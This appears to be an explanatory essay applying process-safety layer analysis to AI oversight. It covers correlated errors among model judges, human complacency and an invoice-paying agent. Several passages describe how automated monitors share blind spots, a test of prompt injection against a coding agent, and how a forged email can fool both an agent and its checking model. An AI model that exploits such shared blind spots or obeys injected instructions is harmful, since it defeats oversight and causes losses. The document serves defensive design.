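Chemical and fuel companies have rules against this kind of overcounting. In layers of protection analysis (LOPA), an engineer estimates how often a dangerous event starts and multiplies this by the chance that each protective layer fails. Primatech, a safety consultancy, explains that a layer counts only if neither the cause of the event nor the cause of another layer's failure can stop it from working. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers also requires that each layer can be audited, that access to it is secure, and that changes to it are managed.

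The UK guidance *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* says that a simple analysis should not count an alarm as reducing risk if any part of it is shared with another safeguard or with the original fault. Those parts are the sensor, the device that announces the problem, the person who responds, and the equipment that makes the situation safe. The guidance also assumes that an ordinary alarm fails at least one time in ten, however good the operator is.

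In one of the guidance's examples, a worker does a task once a week and makes a dangerous error one time in 100, or 0.52 errors a year. With an alarm that fails one time in ten and an automatic shutoff that fails one time in 100, an accident would occur about once in 1,900 years. If the alarm and the shutoff share a sensor, the engineer can count only one of them. Counting only the shutoff, an accident would occur about once in 190 years.

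The same guidance grades the dependence between people who check each other's work. Dependence is "complete" when there is no good reason to think the checker would notice what the first person missed. It is low when the checker is sufficiently independent and the check is designed to reveal the errors likely to occur. If in doubt, a company should claim no benefit from checking.

*Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis* objects that giving a partly dependent layer no credit can be too pessimistic, just as giving it full credit can be too optimistic. The testers' counts fit this, with a joint miss rate of 10.4%, between the 9.5% predicted by giving the human full credit and the 11.0% predicted by giving none. But companies rarely have such counts, and an engineer who gives no credit at least errs on the safe side.

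A designer of AI systems can check whether safeguards share a component, as an engineer does in layer of protection analysis (LOPA). If a person and a classifier judge an action from the same line of text, they share a sensor. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) lists other things that layers commonly share, such as an electricity supply or a location. In software, the equivalents include a password, a cloud account and a configuration file.

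### One model checking another

Developers often use one language model to check another's work. Different models make many of the same errors, even when they come from different companies, so the second model is not an independent check.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company were more alike, but so were more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) used a different measure of similarity and also found that more accurate models were more alike. It also found that models give higher marks to answers from models similar to themselves.

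A panel of models is therefore worth fewer opinions than it has members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would have been expected to do this less than once. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

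effective votes = models ÷ (1 + (models − 1) × average correlation) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6 independent votes. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Those people often disagreed, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings.

Newer models don't seem to be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges are each wrong in a share *p* of cases and their errors have correlation *r*, then

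share both get wrong = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors are independent. Small models that anyone can download were much less accurate, averaging 66%, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the leading models' errors. The table uses these figures to estimate what a second judge would add to a first judge that is wrong 8% of the time.

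| Second judge | Both wrong | Share of the first judge's errors it catches | Cases where it wrongly disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate and independent (hypothetical) | 0.6% | 92% | 7% |
| Leading model from another company | 4.8% | 40% | 3% |
| Small downloadable model | about 3.6% | about 55% | about 30% |

The small model catches more of the first judge's errors because it fails on different cases, but it also wrongly disputes nearly a third of all cases. Someone would have to settle those disputes, and as with human reviewers, the needless corrections could outweigh the useful ones.

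A majority vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The vote fell short even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

A second model can still be useful when its errors are correlated with the first's. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed their own code after a formal proof had shown that it contained security flaws. They recognized 70 of the 89 examples (79%) as vulnerable, so they could often identify weaknesses they had failed to avoid when writing. However, every example was flawed, so the test doesn't show how often they would have flagged sound code.

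Anthropic also commissioned a test of agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other text that the agent reads. Out of 720 attempts against OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.0% succeeded when nothing reviewed the agent's actions and 5.8% succeeded with Codex's automated review. The review prevented roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI has since released a newer version of the review.

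It is less clear whether a different model reviews work better than the model that wrote it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's top model, so the gain may come from the second model's ability rather than from using two different models. Song also had to exclude some records because their origin was uncertain.

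Giving a checker different information probably makes it more independent than choosing one from a different developer. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) notes that a model reviewing code without a separate statement of what the code should do can only compare the code with itself. Likewise, a second model in the claims system would do better to look up the policy's terms than to read the first model's summary of them. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), replacing one of seven model judges with the result of a separate verification procedure made the panel more accurate, but only in cases where the vote was close.

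### Do safeguards make people careless?

Critics of adding safeguards argue that people may offset the extra safety by paying less attention or taking bigger risks. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents, cites older studies that linked seat belt laws to more aggressive driving and helmet rules to rougher play in youth ice hockey. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (2025) cites evidence that new drivers crash more often after training to handle skids.

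In a laboratory experiment reported in *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the others checked boards that a robot had apparently inspected first. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects correctly. Of the five it missed, the students who worked after it found 3.3 on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone. Both groups looked at almost the whole surface of the boards, so the students paired with the robot seem to have looked without paying full attention.

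The robot still made the inspection much better. It missed 5.2% of the defects, and the students who inspected after it missed 34% of those, so together they missed 1.8%. If the students had been as attentive as people working alone, the rate would have been 0.8%. Without the robot, people would have missed about 16%, assuming that the other defects were as hard to find as those five. The loss of attention roughly doubled the remaining errors but removed only a small part of the robot's benefit.

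Hiding the first reviewer's result from the second can help keep the second from making less effort. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports later experiments in which pairs of people inspected images one after the other, as two radiologists might. When the second person couldn't see the first one's marks, there was no sign of reduced effort. Second inspectors who could see the marks searched for less time, but they found about as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. Pairs found more targets than individuals in both cases. So it makes sense to hide the first opinion when a missed error would be very harmful, and to show it when false alarms are the bigger concern.

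Riskier use could do more damage than inattention because it creates more dangerous situations. In the tester experiment, the classifier let through 116 dangerous commands and the testers let through 910, so the number of dangerous attempts would have to rise almost eightfold to cancel the classifier's advantage. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. That suggests only a modest increase in use, but it doesn't show what people use the agent for. A developer who comes to trust the classifier may let the agent work on a production database for the first time, where an error would do more harm.

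One response is to set the limits before giving the system more freedom. The claims agency's automatic stop keeps the loss from repeated payments below $5 million even if nobody is watching. The agency can also decide in advance what evidence would justify a higher limit. For example, it might raise the cap on unreviewed payments from $1,000 to $5,000 only after checking 3,000 payments and finding no errors, which would give it 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are wrong.

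This works only if the limits still suit how the system is used. At Buncefield, the depot was handling more fuel than before, which put more pressure on staff and made deliveries harder to monitor. Staff had come to rely on the alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full. A company should therefore reconsider its limits whenever a system takes on more or different work, and someone other than the manager who benefits from the extra work should approve any increase.

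### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to read suppliers' invoices, draft payments, make them, and update suppliers' bank details. The agent makes about 50 payments a day. The designer gives each action its own safeguards.

| Action | Check | Cap | Record | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Software compares it with the purchase order | The agent can open only the invoice mailbox | The original email and the figures the agent took from it | None needed |
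| Draft a payment | A second model compares the draft with the invoice | No draft may exceed the value of the order | The draft and the second model's answer | Delete the draft |
| Pay | Software confirms that the account matches the supplier file | A person must approve payments above $10,000 | The bank's confirmation, with a fixed identifier | Ask the bank to recover the money, which may fail |
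| Change bank details | The second model judges whether the request is genuine, and the agent emails the sender to confirm | Five changes a day | The old and new details | Restore the old details |

One forged email can defeat nearly all of the safeguards in this design. A fraudster writes in the name of a supplier that the company pays $8,000 a week and asks for future payments to go to a new account. If the email convinces the agent, it may well convince the second model, which reads the same text. The agent then asks the sender to confirm, and the fraudster does. From then on, every payment matches a real invoice and the supplier file, and stays below $10,000. If the supplier asks about its missing money after six weeks, the company has lost $48,000. Restoring the old bank details won't recover that money, even though changing them seems to be one of the easiest actions to reverse.

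The safeguards can fail together because they all rely on the email, directly or through the supplier file. The designer can make each one rely on something else.

| Safeguard | Why the forged email defeats it | Changed design |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The agent can edit the supplier file | The agent can only propose a change |
| Check | The second model reads the same email | An employee calls the supplier on a number the company already had, without seeing either model's opinion |
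| Confirmation | The reply comes from the fraudster | Software also notifies the supplier's previous address |
| Cap | Every payment is of normal size | The first payment to a new account is at most $500, and the rest wait until the supplier confirms by phone that it arrived |
| Record | The change looks routine | The finance team receives a daily list of changed accounts |

The phone call costs little. If ten suppliers a month change their details and each call takes 15 minutes, the calls take 30 hours a year and cost $1,200 at $40 an hour. If the company receives four forged requests a year and the models miss 20% of them, the original design loses an average of $38,400 a year. If the call misses 5% of the forgeries that get past the models, the average loss falls to $1,920, before counting the benefit of the new cap. The best forgers may also be the best at deceiving people by phone, but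 even if the call missed 25% of those forgeries, the average loss would be only $9,600.

The designer should then look for other events that could defeat the new design. The supplier's phone number is probably in the same file as its bank details. If the agent can still update phone numbers, a fraudster could send a harmless-looking notice of a new number in March and a forged change of account in April, and the employee checking the change would call the fraudster. Contact details therefore need the same protection as bank details. An administrator's stolen password could also defeat several safeguards at once if it let someone edit the supplier file, raise the caps and erase the log. The company can prevent that by requiring a different person's credentials for each.
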